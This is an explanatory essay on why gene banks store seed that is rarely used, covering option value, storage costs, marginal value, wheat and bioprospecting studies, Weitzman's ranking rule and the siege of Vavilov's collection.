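A backup that will probably never be used can still be worth its cost if it provides insurance, which reduces a possible loss, or option value, which is the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Many collections offer both, but an argument for one doesn't automatically support the other.

### Insurance and option value

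ICARDA's duplicates in Svalbard were insurance against losing its collection near Aleppo. Breeders were already ordering seed from that collection, so ICARDA knew it was valuable but didn't know whether it would be lost. Such a duplicate is worth, on average, the chance of losing the original multiplied by the cost of the loss. If a gene bank has a 0.1% chance each year of losing a collection worth €10 million, a perfect duplicate is worth €10,000 a year. A cautious owner might pay more, as people do when they insure a house against fire.

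Option value arises when nobody yet knows what a thing is worth. A gene bank may have a wild barley that nobody has tested for disease resistance. Keeping the seed lets breeders find out what the barley is good for and then decide whether to use it. Throwing the seed away would remove that choice, whatever they learned later.

Lack of use means different things for a dark archive and a gene bank. If a dark archive never has to open a journal, the publisher has kept the journal online, as everyone wanted. Barley in a gene bank goes unused either because it has no useful genes or because nobody has looked for them.

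A safety duplicate of an untested sample protects the option of using that sample later, so it can't be worth more than that option. If the yearly risk of loss is 0.1%, spending €0.25 a year on a duplicate is worthwhile only if losing the sample would cost at least €250. A gene bank with failing coolers or a war nearby faces a much higher risk, so duplicates of less valuable samples would also be worth paying for.

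### Where the idea came from

In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), the economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the idea that people may value being able to use something even if they never use it. He imagined a private owner of a place like Sequoia National Park whose income from visitors doesn't cover the costs. The owner could charge each visitor the most that person would pay, but still couldn't charge people who stay at home and would pay something to be able to visit one day. Closing the park may therefore make sense for the owner but be a mistake for society, in which case a public subsidy could be justified.

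Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describe the long argument that followed. Weisbrod thought the effect was significant for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably and that are very expensive to restore once lost. Another economist, Millard Long, replied that it mattered only for things with no good substitute. He also thought it was nothing new, calling it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer's surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its actual price.

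The economist Cotton Lindsay compared Weisbrod's option value to an insurance premium, because the buyer pays for relief from uncertainty, so its size depends on how much people dislike risk. In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that option value could be negative even for people who dislike risk, because buying an option is itself a gamble: the buyer loses the fee if she never wants the thing. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind had also shown that the cost of bearing a risk falls almost to zero when a large population shares it. A government that pays for a gene bank spreads the risk over millions of taxpayers, so Weisbrod's kind of option value adds little to the case for funding one.

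Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that keeping an option open can have value even for someone who is indifferent to risk. They considered land that could be developed now or later, where development would be permanent and the benefits of preservation were uncertain but would become clearer with time. A planner who looks only at today's average estimates will develop too readily, because those estimates leave out the chance to learn more before deciding.

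Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same point that year using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry called it the "irreversibility effect", while Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". Fisher (1997) reports in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that economists increasingly dropped the "quasi" as Weisbrod's version of option value lost favour. From here on, "option value" means the value that comes from learning.

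### A sample that costs 1 to store

Suppose a gene bank can store a sample for one period at a cost of 1. In the next period, breeders will find out whether the sample carries a useful gene. There is a 2% chance that it is worth 100, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Using the sample means crossing it into a modern crop, which costs 10.

Suppose a sample has a 2% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless, using it costs 10, and storing it costs 1. If the gene bank had to decide today whether to use the sample, it would throw it away, because using it would return 0.02 × 100 − 10 = −8 on average. If breeders can first learn what the sample is worth, they will spend the 10 only when it is worth 100, for a gain of 90. Keeping the sample is then worth 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 on average, or 0.8 after the storage cost.

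To write this as a formula, let V be the sample's uncertain worth and u the cost of using it. E[ ] is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and max( , 0) means that people use the sample only if they expect to gain from it.

Worth without learning = max(E[V] − u, 0)

Worth with learning = E[max(V − u, 0)]

Option value = E[max(V − u, 0)] − max(E[V] − u, 0)

The two expressions differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. Without learning, people average the outcomes and then choose, whereas with learning they choose after seeing the outcome, so only the cases in which they would use the sample add to the average. In the example, the worth is 0 without learning and 1.8 with it, so the option value is 1.8. Storing the sample is better than either discarding it or using it at once if the option value is greater than the storage cost. This holds for anyone who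 weighs expected costs and benefits, whether a curator, a government or an advanced AI.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove that this quantity is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. Their proof doesn't assume that people dislike risk, but it covers only all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to develop a piece of land. For choices about how much to preserve, the irreversibility effect does not always hold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly resist shifting consumption from one period to another.

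Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the benefit of learning from the benefit of being able to act later. In this example, the whole 1.8 comes from learning, because a breeder who waited a year and learned nothing would still expect to lose 8 by using the sample.

Adding option value to the sample's value of 1.8 would also be a mistake, because the 1.8 already includes it. Economists often make this error, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis. Option value is the gain from making the decision properly, so someone who already does so doesn't need to calculate it separately.

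### Changing one condition at a time

The case for keeping the sample is fragile. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Worth of keeping the sample | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | Keep |
| The chance that it is valuable is 1% | 0.9 | Discard |
| A substitute would cost 40 | 0.6 | Discard |
| Breeders already know that it is worthless | 0 | Discard |
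| Breeders must choose before they learn anything | 0 | Discard |
| Nobody can find or use it | 0 | Discard |
| Storage costs 2 | 1.8 | Discard |

The substitute reduces the benefit of keeping the sample. Breeders without the sample could pay 40 for the substitute, or to reconstruct what they had lost, and still gain 60. They would gain 90 with the sample, which is only 30 more, so the benefit of keeping it is 0.02 × 30, or 0.6.

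Keeping something that will probably never be needed is therefore rational when six conditions hold together:

- Discarding it would be irreversible, or very expensive to undo.
- Its worth is still uncertain.
- Someone can learn more before deciding whether to use it.
- No substitute would do the same job for much less.
- It is cheap to hold.
- Someone will be able to find it and use it.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. It is more useful to ask how much it would cost to recover what was lost or to get something that would serve as well. In the example, keeping the sample is worthwhile if the nearest substitute costs more than 60.

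Uncertainty creates option value only if learning more could change the decision about whether to use the sample. With a 2% chance of success, the option value is 1.8. It rises to 9 at 10%, where using the sample immediately would just break even and learning makes the most difference. It falls to 5 at 50% and to zero at 100%, because breeders then already know the sample is valuable and can use it.

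The example leaves out the cost of testing, which requires someone to grow the plants, infect them with a disease and record what happens. After storage costs, the sample's expected surplus is only 0.8, so testing it routinely at a cost of 1 would turn the surplus into a loss.

Gene banks can wait until a disease appears before they test their collections for resistance. Koo and Wright (1999), in *The Timing of Evaluation of Genebank Accessions and the Effects of Biotechnology*, worked out when waiting is the better choice. Searching before a disease arrives may waste money, but if the gene bank waits for an outbreak, farmers suffer losses during the search. In their model, waiting costs less if an outbreak is unlikely enough. Early testing helps most when the risk is intermediate, because a disease that is about to strike leaves little time to search beforehand.

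When the Russian wheat aphid began to damage American wheat in the late 1980s, breeders had not identified any resistant varieties. They found almost nothing useful in the Department of Agriculture's wheat collection and eventually found resistance in varieties from Iran and Russia. By 1991 the aphid had caused an estimated $670 million of damage, though nobody knows how much damage earlier testing would have prevented. Breeders had more warning of barley stripe rust, a fungal disease that devastated crops in Europe and South America in the 1970s, so they looked for resistant barley and were ready when the disease reached the United States in 1990.

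Delay is risky for living samples because seeds keep ageing. If the sample in the example has less than a 56% chance of still being alive when breeders want it, its worth falls below 1 and the gene bank should discard it or replace it with fresh seed. Poor records lower a sample's worth in the same way, so if staff have only a 50% chance of finding it, it is worth 0.9 instead of 1.8.

### What it costs to hold a seed sample

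Storing seed costs little enough to make option value a serious argument for keeping it. Koo, Pardey and Wright (2003), in *The economic costs of conserving genetic resources at the CGIAR centres*, calculated that the returns on a $61 million endowment would pay to conserve all 666,000 accessions in the network's gene banks forever, assuming a real interest rate of 4%. That is about $92 per accession, or roughly $3.50 a year, in 2000 dollars.

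Sending samples to breeders and others would cost another $88 million, so by this estimate, making the collection available costs more than keeping it alive. A budget for cold storage alone would leave out much of the work needed to make a stored sample useful.

The $92 is an average, and crops that gene banks keep as living plants or in test tubes cost much more to keep than dry seed. A gene bank that could not share laboratories and field staff with a larger research centre would probably pay more too. The calculation also assumes that methods and costs never change.

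Koo and colleagues suggest that keeping a seed collection is justified if it costs less than the lowest estimate of its benefits that people can agree on. This avoids the nearly impossible task of valuing the collection for all time. The test works well when storage is cheap, as it is for wheat. It helps much less with a frozen rhinoceros cell, because the cost of turning the cell into a living animal is so large and uncertain.

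### How large is option value in practice?

Economists have measured option value in very few real cases. One of the cases most similar to a gene bank involves a perennial wild relative of maize that is immune to several major viral diseases. A search in the late 1970s turned it up in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico, where development could have wiped it out.

Fisher and Hanemann asked how much the chance of such a discovery should have mattered to someone deciding whether to develop the land. They assumed a 25% chance that the plant would bring any benefit, and a benefit of $6.82 billion in the best case. On average, the future benefits of preserving the land came to $0.76 billion, far below the $3.11 billion from developing it. Even so, the option value was $0.33 billion, so development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that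 amount.

The supply and demand figures for maize came from published research, but Fisher and Hanemann made up the probabilities as an illustration. They also admit to "cheating", because they already knew that someone had found the plant. The example shows that option value can be large even when the average outcome favours destruction, but it can't show how often real land or seeds have such a value.

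A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which the OECD describes, found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to people in other countries.

Option value can also count against a conservation project. Money spent on a new building is as hard to recover as a discarded seed, so there may be a benefit in waiting to see whether anyone needs the building. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, researchers estimated how much compensation people would want for paying now instead of waiting a year to learn more. The compensation came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Only 158 people took part, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the reasoning applies to vaults. Building a new vault commits the owner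 to far more than keeping an existing sample for another year.

### How discounting shrinks distant benefits

Economists discount future benefits because money can earn a return in the meantime. At an interest rate of 4%, 2 invested today grows to about 100 in a century. A benefit of 100 that arrives in a century is therefore worth about 2 today. The general formula is

present value = future benefit / (1 + r)^t

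where r is the interest rate and t the number of years.

| Interest rate | 100 in 50 years is worth today | 100 in 100 years is worth today | Years until the example's 1.8 shrinks to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 | 37 | 59 |
| 2% | 37 | 14 | 30 |
| 4% | 14 | 2 | 15 |

The last column shows how long the gene bank could store the example sample before it is needed and still break even, if it paid the storage cost of 1 only once. At 4%, the limit is 15 years. If storage cost 1 every year, those 15 years would cost about 11.6 in today's money, for an expected benefit of 1.

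Discounting weakens the case for keeping a sample much less if it might be needed in any year than if it would be useful only in the 22nd century. New crop diseases keep appearing, and Koo and colleagues point out that breeders can use a stored sample repeatedly. If a sample has a 2% chance each year of bringing a net gain of 90 the following year, keeping it for one more year costs 1 and brings an expected gain worth about 1.7 today, at an interest rate of 4%. The owner can repeat this calculation each year and stop storing the sample when the odds get worse.

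A lower interest rate makes distant benefits worth more today, but it also makes permanent storage more expensive, because an endowment earns less. At 2%, the CGIAR gene banks would need an endowment of about $120 million to conserve their seeds, nearly twice what they would need at 4%. But benefits a century away would be worth seven times as much, so collections kept for the distant future would still look better at the lower rate.

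Scarcity can offset some of the discounting. If a forest or an old variety becomes 2% more valuable each year as similar ones disappear, a 4% interest rate reduces its future benefits only about as fast as a 2% rate normally would. Even so, no ordinary calculation could have justified carving eclipse records on tortoise shells for their eventual use in geophysics, because even at 1% a year, a trillion-dollar benefit 3,200 years away is worth about one and a half cents.

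### Why a tiny chance of great value isn't enough

If a sample has a one in a million chance of being worth 200 million, its expected value is 200, and by that measure it is worth storing at a cost of 1. The arithmetic is correct, but almost anything might turn out to be extremely valuable, so the same reasoning seems to justify keeping every seed, bone and file in existence.

The weak point is the probability, because the decision depends entirely on it and there is no evidence for such a small number. Nobody can tell a one in a million chance from a one in a billion chance by looking at a seed packet, yet at one in a billion the sample is worth only 0.2 and the gene bank should throw it out. A claim of 2% can be tested, because breeders who try 1,000 such samples should find about 20 good ones.

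The argument also gives a curator no way to choose which samples to store if every unwanted breeding line and uncollected weed has the same tiny chance of being priceless. A gene bank with enough money to look after 1,000 samples properly may lose some of its best ones if it accepts 5,000. Money spent on samples unlikely to be needed could instead go towards testing more promising ones or sending duplicates abroad.

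One way to check a small probability is to work out what it implies for a whole collection. At $92 per accession, the CGIAR seed collections would cover their storage costs if one accession in about 11,000 eventually had a use worth $1 million in today's money, or 61 such uses across all 666,000 accessions. Breeders can debate whether 61 is realistic more usefully than whether a particular barley might be priceless. Someone who puts the chance at 1% for every accession is predicting more than 6,600 million-dollar uses, and should be able to point to some that have already happened. Only uses that no other accession could supply would count, so the answer also depends on how much each additional sample adds to a collection.

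Even a small chance that something will be needed can justify storing it, if there is some evidence for that chance. American breeders had good reason to search for barley that resisted stripe rust, because the fungus was already destroying crops on two other continents. They knew which disease to test for and what an outbreak could do.

### Is an option worth anything if nobody uses it?

Storing samples can be worthwhile even though most will never be used, because the owner has to decide what to keep before knowing which ones it will need. A gene bank that keeps 1,000 samples like the one in the example pays 1,000 for storage. On average, 20 prove valuable and bring in 1,800, so the gene bank gains 800 even though the other 980 are worthless. It could save more money by keeping only the 20, but it doesn't know which they are.

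Koo and Wright similarly argue that money spent testing for a disease that never arrives looks wasted only in hindsight. A sample can be worth keeping even if no one ever uses it, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down.

The objection is stronger when it concerns a whole collection. If each sample had a 2% chance of being valuable, a curator who tested 100 samples would still find nothing 13% of the time, but one who tested 300 would find nothing only 0.2% of the time. A curator who finds nothing in 300 samples should therefore conclude that the chance is probably well below 2% and consider discarding similar samples.

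A gene bank sample has option value only if somebody tests it at some point. Koo and Wright cite figures from 1984 showing that 95% of samples had no data on traits such as yield and disease resistance. More recent FAO figures suggest that most samples still lack a proper description.

*From preserving options to exercising options*, a post on a blog about agricultural biodiversity, reports that farmers in Kenya helped to test a large sorghum collection by evaluating 2,041 accessions. They picked out 393 with traits they liked, then chose 46, or 2.3% of the total, for saving seed and further evaluation. Their choices give the gene bank a much better idea of which seed to multiply and send out, though they don't put a price on those 46.

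## How much is one more stored sample worth?

A gene bank can be worth millions of dollars even when one more sample would add less than a dollar to its value. Economists call this added amount the sample's marginal value. It can be low because breeders usually need a trait from only one plant, so samples that carry the same trait are substitutes. A curator deciding whether to accept or discard a sample needs to know its marginal value, which can be far below the average value of the samples already in the freezer.

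### Why one more sample adds so little

Suppose each sample has the same chance p of carrying a useful trait, independently of the others. The chance that one sample lacks it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n samples lack it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one sample has the trait is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

One more sample makes a difference only if it has the trait and none of the others does. The chance of that is p × (1 − p)^n. Multiplying it by what the trait is worth gives the marginal value of the sample, before the costs of storing and testing it. For a trait worth $1 million, the results are:

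| Samples already stored | Trait in 1 sample in 100: chance the collection has it | Value of one more sample | Trait in 1 sample in 10,000: chance the collection has it | Value of one more sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $10,000 | 0% | $100 |
| 100 | 63% | $3,660 | 1% | $99 |
| 500 | 99.3% | $66 | 5% | $95 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | $0.43 | 10% | $90 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost $0 | 63% | $37 |

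If the trait is common, a collection of 1,000 samples is worth almost the full $1 million, but the next sample adds only 43 cents. If the trait is rare, the next sample adds $90. Large collections are therefore useful mainly for finding rare traits.

One more sample adds the most value when p is 1/(n + 1), and even then it adds only about 0.37/n of the trait's value. For a trait worth $1 million, that is at most about $370 in a collection of 1,000 samples, or $4 in a collection of 100,000, however common or rare the trait is.

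These figures cover one search for one trait. Breeders can search the same sample again for other traits, and the values of those searches add up. Real samples are also not independent. A second sample from the same village probably carries much the same genes as the first, so it adds less than the formula suggests, while a sample from an unexplored region may add more.

### Would drug companies pay to save wild species?

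In the 1990s some conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect forests as sources of new medicines. *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) used a search model of this kind to estimate the most a company would pay to keep one more species available, and found that the amount was modest. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* explains why. If useful compounds are common, one more species is redundant, and if they are so rare that redundancy is unlikely, any particular species will almost certainly contain nothing useful.

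Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting and biodiversity conservation*, list the assumptions behind the estimate that one more species is worth about $9,400. There are 250,000 plant species, each with a 12 in a million chance of yielding a given drug. A success brings in $450 million, a test costs $3,600, companies carry out about 10.5 searches a year, and the discount rate is 10%.

Simpson and his co-authors chose the probability that made this value as high as possible. The value also depends heavily on the cost of a test. The expected revenue from testing one species is $5,400, so if a test cost that much instead of $3,600, the species would be worth nothing.

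In Western Ecuador, the most promising of the 18 areas in the study, protecting one more hectare saves only about 0.002 of a species on average. That makes the hectare worth $21 to drug companies, far less than a landowner could expect to earn from developing it.

Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches for drugs at random. For example, frogs have no hard shell and protect themselves with toxins, so a company looking for powerful compounds has a reason to start with them. Rausser and Small divided the 18 areas into sites of 1,000 hectares, ranked them by how many plant species grow nowhere else, and assumed that companies would test the best sites first. A promising site saves a company the cost of searching poor ones, so it should be willing to pay extra for that site. They estimated that the best land was worth about $9,000 a hectare, though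 they used the plant counts only as a stand-in for better scientific evidence.

Costello and Ward tested this explanation by rerunning the calculation with the sites in random order. If good information accounted for the high value, it should have fallen to somewhere near $21. Instead it fell from $9,177 to $8,836, and even searching the worst sites first gave $8,455. Nearly all of the gap between the two studies came from other assumptions:

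| What Rausser and Small assumed | Effect on the value of a hectare |
|---|---|
| 39,605 species to search instead of 250,000 | × 12.5 |
| Each extra hectare adds new species at the full average rate instead of a quarter of it | × 4 |
| About 26 searches a year instead of 10.5 | × 2.5 |
| A test costs about $914 per species instead of $3,600 | × 2.5 |
| A coding error in the discounting | × 1.1 |
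| Some sites are better than others | × 1.2 |
| Companies search the best sites first | × 1.04 |

The number of competing species matters most, again because of substitution. With fewer alternatives, each remaining species is more likely to be the only source of a drug.

Neither study had defended its numbers in detail, so Costello and Ward collected a range of values for each from published research, databases and laboratories. On average, a hectare in the most species-rich area was worth $1.23 to drug companies, and 95% of their estimates were below $1.69. The most favourable combination of assumptions gave $300. When they assumed that some species were better prospects than others and that companies tested those first, the average rose to $14.

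Rausser and Small were therefore right that differences between species can matter a lot, because $14 is more than ten times $1.23. But $14 is still too little to pay for much conservation. The value would become substantial only after a catastrophe. If just 62,500 plant species survived, the average would rise to about $700 a hectare.

A low marginal value doesn't mean that gene banks are too large, because a sample can still be worth more than it costs to store. A packet of seed takes up a small space in a freezer, while protecting a hectare of forest means giving up whatever else the owner could do with it.

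### Searching for wheat that resists an aphid

Gollin, Smale and Skovmand (1998), in *Optimal Search in Ex situ Collections of Wheat Genetic Resources*, applied the search model to actual wheat data, including the search for resistance to the Russian wheat aphid. The US Department of Agriculture tested 41,109 wheat accessions, most of them modern varieties and breeding lines. Slightly more than 100 had useful resistance, and none of those was a spring bread wheat, the type the study focused on.

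Gollin and his co-authors fitted a smooth curve to resistance scores for 10,190 landraces. They then simulated drawing random samples of different sizes and recorded how often a sample included at least one landrace with useful resistance. To estimate what a success would be worth, they added up the crop losses that resistant varieties would prevent over 35 years. They allowed for the time needed to breed the varieties, for gradual adoption by farmers and for new types of aphid that would overcome the resistance after about 15 years.

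Testing one landrace cost about $83. Breeders should therefore keep testing until the expected benefit of one more test falls to $83. The best size for the search depended heavily on how much wheat the aphid threatened:

| Area affected | Benefit if breeders find resistance | Best number of landraces to test | Chance of success | Expected gain after testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million hectares | $1.2 million | 4,700 | 72% | $0.46 million |
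| 9 million hectares | $3.8 million | 10,000 | 92% | $2.6 million |
| 23 million hectares (worldwide) | $18.6 million | 18,000 | 98% | $16.7 million |

All three rows assume that it takes 10 years to transfer the resistance into breeding material and another 10 to produce varieties for farmers.

Very large searches can therefore be worthwhile, which is a good argument for large collections. But at the best search size, the expected benefit of the last landrace only just covers the $83 test, leaving nothing to pay for storage. The study treated the gene bank's running costs as fixed, so it shows how many landraces to test for one pest, not how many to keep. Storing the last few thousand would have to be justified by their value for other pests and traits.

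Knowing where to look made most of this testing unnecessary. Resistance was common among 1,089 landraces from Iran, so a sample of just 15 was almost certain to include a resistant one. Breeders looking for resistance to this aphid could therefore ignore thousands of landraces from other countries and most of the Iranian ones. This knowledge was worth between $0.73 million and $1.69 million, depending on the area affected, which supports Rausser and Small's general point with real data.

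### Why useful wheat can stay in the freezer

Breeders can have good reasons to ignore an accession even when it has the trait they want. Septoria tritici leaf blotch, a fungal disease, affects more than 10 million hectares of wheat. Almost all of the 1,729 tested accessions of emmer, an ancient type of wheat, had useful resistance to it, compared with only a few of 1,834 modern breeding lines. Gollin and colleagues still found that breeders should search only the breeding lines.

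A breeding line cost about $6 to test and an emmer accession about $80. Testing 152 breeding lines, for about $900, gave a 99% chance of finding useful resistance. Breeders could transfer that resistance into their programme in two years, compared with at least five for resistance from emmer. Because farmers would benefit sooner, searching the breeding lines was worth about $7 million, while searching emmer was worth $6.4 million even if the first accession tested was certain to be resistant.

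Emmer becomes useful when the breeding lines lack resistance, or when breeders want a second, different source of it in case the fungus overcomes the first. CIMMYT searched its emmer for the second reason. *Searching an Ex Situ Collection of Wheat Genetic Resources* (Gollin, Smale and Skovmand, 2000), the published version of the study, concludes that rare use does not imply low marginal value, and that it can be efficient to leave landraces "unused" for many years.

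But rare use doesn't imply a high value either, since breeders would also seldom ask for worthless seed. The aphid case shows that landraces can be valuable as a group, but two diseases and pests are too few to show how often such cases arise.

The wheat study also did not estimate what one more accession would be worth. In *A Sourcebook*, a review of research on the economics of gene banks, Smale (2019) found only one published estimate. It covered the US soybean collection and a single pest, the soybean cyst nematode, and put the expected benefit of adding an accession at 36 to 61 times the cost of acquiring, storing and testing it. That leaves a wide margin for error, but the result may not apply to other crops, and Smale was an author of both the soybean and wheat studies.

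A study of rice implies a much larger figure of $325,000 per accession. It found that every 1,000 accessions added to the International Rice Research Institute's catalogue was associated with 5.8 additional varieties, worth $325 million in total. Gollin, who co-wrote the study, has since urged caution because it could not show that the new accessions led to the new varieties.

### What one more accession costs to keep

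In *Costing the Ex Situ Conservation of Genetic Resources* (1999), Pardey, Koo and colleagues measured the cost of storage at CIMMYT, which then had about 123,000 wheat and 17,000 maize accessions.

| Cost per accession | Wheat | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| One more year, if the seed is in good condition | $0.27 | $2.05 |
| One more year, if staff have to test and regenerate the seed | $3.94 | $145.76 |
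| Indefinite storage | $9.51 | $82.21 |
| Indefinite storage, with a share of buildings, equipment and senior staff | $29 | $260 |

The figures for indefinite storage assume a 4% interest rate and regeneration every 50 years, starting 50 years from now. Maize costs more mainly because it cross-pollinates, which makes regeneration more laborious. CIMMYT's new cold store was well below capacity, so adding one more packet did not require more space or another manager. The third row is therefore the better guide to the cost of one extra accession, and the last row to the cost of a whole collection.

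Testing a landrace once for aphid resistance cost almost nine times as much as storing a wheat accession indefinitely. A curator can therefore have good reason to keep a sample that isn't yet worth testing. In the earlier example of a rare trait and 10,000 stored samples, one more sample is worth $37 before costs. That is less than the $83 cost of a test, but it would justify paying for storage if a cheaper test were likely to become available soon.

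Duplicates are harder to justify, especially in maize. When a maize accession needs regenerating, Pardey and colleagues calculate that it is worth spending up to about $140 to find out whether CIMMYT already has another copy. If another gene bank has the same accession, it may be cheaper to discard CIMMYT's copy and request fresh seed later, unless somebody is likely to need it within two or three years for maize, or seven to ten for wheat. This saves money only if the other gene bank keeps its seed alive and answers requests, and many do not.

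### Weitzman's rule for choosing what to leave out

A gene bank that can't afford everything has to compare samples that differ in cost, usefulness and risk of loss. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined the same difficulty for Noah, whose ark is too small for every species. Weitzman's solution gives each species a score:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinct the species is from its relatives, and U is any other value people place on it. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) gives the examples of pandas, which are cute, and goats, which are useful. ΔP is how much a place on the ark would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is the cost of that place. Noah boards the species with the highest score first and works down the list until the ark is full.

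Keeping D and U separate prevents a common confusion. *What to Preserve* (Weitzman, 1993) gives the example of the whooping crane, which people often say they want to save for the sake of diversity when they really mean that it is beautiful or majestic. Diversity in Weitzman's sense depends only on how different the members of a collection are from one another.

The rule can be applied to seeds in the same way. The scores below use made-up values:

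| Sample | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat landrace that only one elderly farmer still grows | 10 | 5 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Wild relative of a crop, found at one threatened site | 40 | 5 | 0.40 | 90 | 0.20 |
| Maize landrace that thousands of farmers grow | 30 | 20 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.03 |
| Wheat breeding line with many near-copies in other gene banks | 1 | 9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |

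The maize landrace has the highest combined value but ranks third because farmers are already keeping it alive. The wild relative ranks below the wheat landrace, despite being four times as distinct, because it costs nine times as much to keep. A sample that would probably die even in the gene bank would also score badly, however rare it was. CIMMYT's decision to stop maintaining tens of thousands of old barley breeding lines is consistent with this reasoning, since lines from one programme tend to share many parents.

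The formula gives a curator no way to measure D and U on the same scale. Someone has to decide how much usefulness would make up for a loss of distinctiveness, and reasonable people will disagree. *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (Metrick and Weitzman, 1998) compared a similar ranking with American decisions about endangered species, and concluded that the central problem in preserving biodiversity was that its goals were vague.

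Rankings can also go out of date. If the near-copies of the wheat breeding line were lost, the line's D and ΔP would both rise, but a curator who had already thrown it away could not get it back.

### What cheap DNA sequencing changes

Sequencing makes it easier to recognise near-copies and to decide which samples to test first. In genomic prediction, researchers sequence many samples, measure a trait in some of them, and use the statistical relationship between DNA and the trait to predict how the rest will perform. Breeders then grow and test only the most promising ones.

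Using DNA sequences to predict which landraces are resistant could save breeders a lot of money. The success rates in the aphid study imply that roughly one landrace in 4,000 had useful resistance, so 10,000 landraces would include two or three on average. Testing all 10,000 costs about $830,000 and has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If the predictions reliably placed the resistant landraces in the top 500, breeders could test only those and have the same chance of success for about $41,500, plus the cost of sequencing. They could also reuse the sequences to search for other traits.

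However, a perfect ranking is unlikely for this kind of trait. Researchers can't estimate the effect of a gene variant that is missing from the plants they have measured, and a variant found in one landrace in 4,000 will usually be missing. Genomic prediction should work better for traits such as height or yield, which depend on many common variants. Large collections are most valuable for rare traits, which are the hardest to predict.

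Cheaper testing would make more samples worth testing. In the search model, if a resistant landrace is worth $3.8 million and one in 4,000 is resistant, cutting the cost of a test from $83 to $8.30 raises the best number of landraces to test from about 9,700 to 19,000.

Rausser and Small prove that when ordinary samples are plentiful, cheaper testing lowers the value of samples that already look promising. Part of the promising samples' value comes from saving breeders the expense of testing the others, and that saving shrinks as tests become cheaper.

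Koo and Wright found that fast, cheap tests strengthen the case for searching for resistant varieties before a disease arrives. Suppose a search costs $100,000, the chance of an outbreak is 5% a year and the interest rate is 4%. A gene bank that waits may not have to pay for many years, if ever, so its expected cost in today's money is about $56,000. Searching now costs about $44,000 more. If the cost of a search falls by 90%, the difference falls to about $4,400, while farmers still benefit just as much from having resistant varieties sooner.

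Gene banks may still have a reason to delay testing their samples if they expect testing to become much cheaper soon. Koo and Wright found that an expected breakthrough in testing favours waiting, whereas an expected breakthrough in breeding can favour starting earlier.

The wheat and soybean studies were done before sequencing became cheap, and Smale's review suggested using the wheat model to work out what genetic data are worth. The original wheat results already indicate that getting resistance to farmers sooner could add more value than making testing cheaper. In the worldwide aphid case, free testing would have saved at most $1.5 million. Cutting the delay between finding resistance and getting it to farmers from 20 years to seven would have raised the benefit from $18.6 million to $166 million, enough to justify testing every landrace in CIMMYT's gene bank.

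## Why did governments, scientists and donors build these collections?

The founders of most of the world's gene banks mainly wanted to keep plant breeders supplied with seed, and many governments wanted that seed under their own control. Making spare copies in case of disaster became standard policy only in the 1970s. Most gene banks were built before economists worked out, in the late 1990s, how many wheat samples were worth searching.

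Founders' own statements are weak evidence of their motives, because people who need money tend to describe a project in the way most likely to attract it. *Arctic Seed Vault*, a Crop Trust web page, calls the Svalbard vault "an insurance policy for the world's food supply", but the Crop Trust also raises funds for the vault. It helps to look at who paid, what they collected, what they copied and who may use it. Different motives should lead to different behaviour:

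| Motive | What founders would probably do |
|---|---|
| Expected use | Collect the crops that breeders work on, test them and send them out |
| Insurance | Copy what they already have and store the copies far away |
| Sovereignty | Keep seed at home even if another country has it, and control who gets it |
| Reputation | Choose a striking site or contents and publicise them |
| Care for the thing itself | Keep things they never expect to use, even at a cost to themselves |

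The last motive includes a sense of duty to descendants and what economists call existence value, the amount people will pay for something to exist even if they never expect to use it.

### Seed for Soviet and American breeders

The Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov built one of the first great seed collections in the 1920s and 1930s. He and his colleagues gathered crops across the Soviet Union and in Afghanistan, Ethiopia and Latin America. The seeds helped him study how crops had evolved, but he collected them mainly to improve Soviet farming, according to a 1974 historical survey in *Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research*, a World Bank archive file on the early international funding of gene banks.

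The Soviet secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. German forces besieged Leningrad, the home of his institute, from September 1941 to January 1944. His staff guarded the seed collection from rats and thieves and refused to eat it, even as several of them starved to death, including the keeper of the rice. Accounts of the number of deaths differ, but many give a figure of at least nine.

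The siege shows how much the staff cared about the collection, but their reasons are hard to separate. They may have valued it for its own sake. They also expected their country to need the seeds after the war, and theft of state property could bring severe punishment. Their sacrifice is little evidence of why the Soviet state had paid for the collection.

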